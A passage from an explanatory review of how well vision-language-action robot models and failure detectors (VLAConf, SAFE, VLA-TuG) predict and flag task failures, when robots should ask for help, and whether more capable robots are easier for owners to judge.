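A forecast can be well calibrated and still not help an owner decide which trials to supervise. On the standard simulated tasks, a program that always predicted π0.5's overall success rate had a lower calibration error than VLAConf (0.017 compared with 0.062), but it gave every trial the same forecast. Given a random failed trial and a random successful one, VLAConf would rate the failed one as riskier 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which is the best the constant forecast could do.

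The results on a real arm are less encouraging. The robot put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 trials, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. The forecasts' Brier scores on these tasks were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Always forecasting a task's overall success rate would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, slightly better on every task. An owner with a new task doesn't know that rate, so the forecasts might still help her, but after watching 50 trials she may do as well without them.

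### Noticing failure during a trial

A forecast made before the robot moves can help an owner decide whether to give it a task. A warning partway through the task comes too late for that, but it makes assigning the task less risky because someone can step in before the robot breaks anything.

In simulation, *SAFE*, the detector trained on a policy's activations, scored a failed trial as riskier than a successful one 81 per cent of the time on tasks from its training and 78 per cent of the time on unseen tasks. However, this measure uses the highest score from the whole trial, so a warning counts even if it comes after the object has fallen to the floor.

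Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count only warnings that come no later than the failure. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, on what happens before a failure and leave out what comes afterwards. Its score is the average percentage of failures it catches in time as the false-alarm rate on successful trials varies from 0 to 40 per cent. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that sounded alarms at random would score at most 20. The last column gives the score of the version of SAFE that Podolinsky and colleagues judged the stronger of the two.

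| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Simulation, new combination of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| Simulation, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot, new task | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

Neither detector did much better than chance on unseen tasks with the real robot. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini, a commercial AI model, to label when each failure began in the videos, so the scores also depend on those labels.

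An owner might prefer a guarantee to an average. Podolinsky and colleagues set the alarm so that, with 90 per cent confidence, false alarms stay below a chosen limit and the share of failures caught in time stays above a chosen minimum. If the calibration data can't support both conditions, the method gives no guarantee, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the targets. Whenever it gave one, both conditions held on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40 to 86 per cent of those runs. The guarantee assumes that future trials resemble the ones used to set the alarm, and a new task breaks that assumption.

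VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, which is close to what Sheidlower and colleagues' participants wanted. On unseen tasks with the real robot, its first guess was only 8 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than always guessing the most common kind.

### When the robot should ask for help

Once it has a warning, the robot can stop and ask for help. Huang and colleagues tried this with VLAConf on 300 simulated trials, in which π0.5 succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time without help. When a more expert policy intervened briefly in the 10 per cent of trials that looked riskiest, success rose to 94.7 per cent, or 18 more successes for 30 interventions. Helping in a random 9 per cent of trials raised it only to 89.7 per cent. However, the researchers picked the riskiest trials after seeing the complete recordings, whereas a working robot would have to decide during the task. More help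 wasn't always better, as success was only 92.0 per cent when 30 per cent of trials got help.

*INSIGHT* (2025) presents a system that uses changes in the model's action probabilities over time to learn when to ask for help. It reports that the system works most reliably when people have labelled in detail the moments when the robot needed help, which takes more work than labelling whole trials.

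A robot that is likely to fail may still have no reason to ask a person for help if that person can't improve its chances. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) therefore trains a navigating robot to predict whether help would be useful, taking into account its recent progress and the skill of the person it would ask.

The risk of waiting to stop the robot also matters. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting a robot continue when its confidence is low but its hand is far from any object, because its confidence becomes more informative as it moves. They would stop it only if its confidence is still low when the hand gets close to an object. In one simulated trial, this rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked over a wine bottle. In another, the robot's confidence dropped during a grasp that succeeded, so the rule would have interrupted it unnecessarily.

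### Whether greater capability narrows the gap

It seems natural that better robots should be easier to judge, since nobody could overestimate a robot that could do everything. If robot B learned to do 85 of the 90 tasks its owner gives it, she would see 5 failures instead of 30, even if her beliefs about it stayed the same. At the 50 per cent threshold, people's expectations matched GPT-4's answers better than those of any smaller model, which supports this view. The robots' own forecasts may improve too. In all four kinds of model that Zollo and Zemel tested, higher success went with a better (lower) Brier score. Part of that is automatic, since a forecaster who always gives the true success rate scores 0.25 when the rate is 50 per cent and 0.05 when it is 95 per cent. Calibration error fell clearly with greater success in only two of the four.

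The objection is that the owner's list of tasks doesn't stay the same. Suppose B's successor has mastered 120 tasks, and its owner is so impressed that she gives it 200, including those 120. It fails at 80 tasks, compared with B's 30, and its success rate is 60 per cent, compared with B's 67. It is worth less than B if a failure does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a success does good. People have good reason to try more tasks with models such as π0.7, which can do some tasks that nobody set out to record. But in earlier evaluations that *SAFE* cites, vision-language-action models succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time on tasks from their training and 30 to 60 per cent on unseen ones, so a robot may be much less reliable when its owner moves it from familiar tasks to new ones.

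People may also watch a better robot less closely. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse a mathematical model of a worker who divides her effort among projects she does with an AI system. If she judges the system's ability correctly, she finishes more projects successfully with a more capable system. If she overrates it, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range of capability, a better system reduces the number she finishes successfully. If she underrates it, she still gains from a better system, but more slowly. The model shows how overrating a system could reduce success, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

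Experience doesn't always correct the error. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. The result applies to the tools of that period, and programmers may find it harder to notice that they are working slowly than a robot's owner does to notice a broken plate.

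Failure alarms also become harder to interpret as a robot improves. Suppose a detector catches 60 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of successful trials. If the robot fails half the time, three in four alarms are real (0.30 out of 0.40). If it fails 10 per cent of the time, one in four is real (0.06 out of 0.24). An owner who has learned to ignore the alarm would miss some of the few remaining failures.

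The two sides disagree mainly about what people do with a better robot. Greater capability almost certainly reduces the number of unpleasant surprises on a fixed list of tasks, but the number rises if the list grows faster than the robot's competence. None of these studies followed people as they chose tasks for a robot better than their last one. Vafa and colleagues' participants never chose any questions, and Sheidlower and colleagues assigned the tasks themselves. Without waiting for research to settle the question, an owner can have fewer surprises if she keeps her old list, checks that the new robot can still do everything on it, and adds a task only after watching the robot try it.
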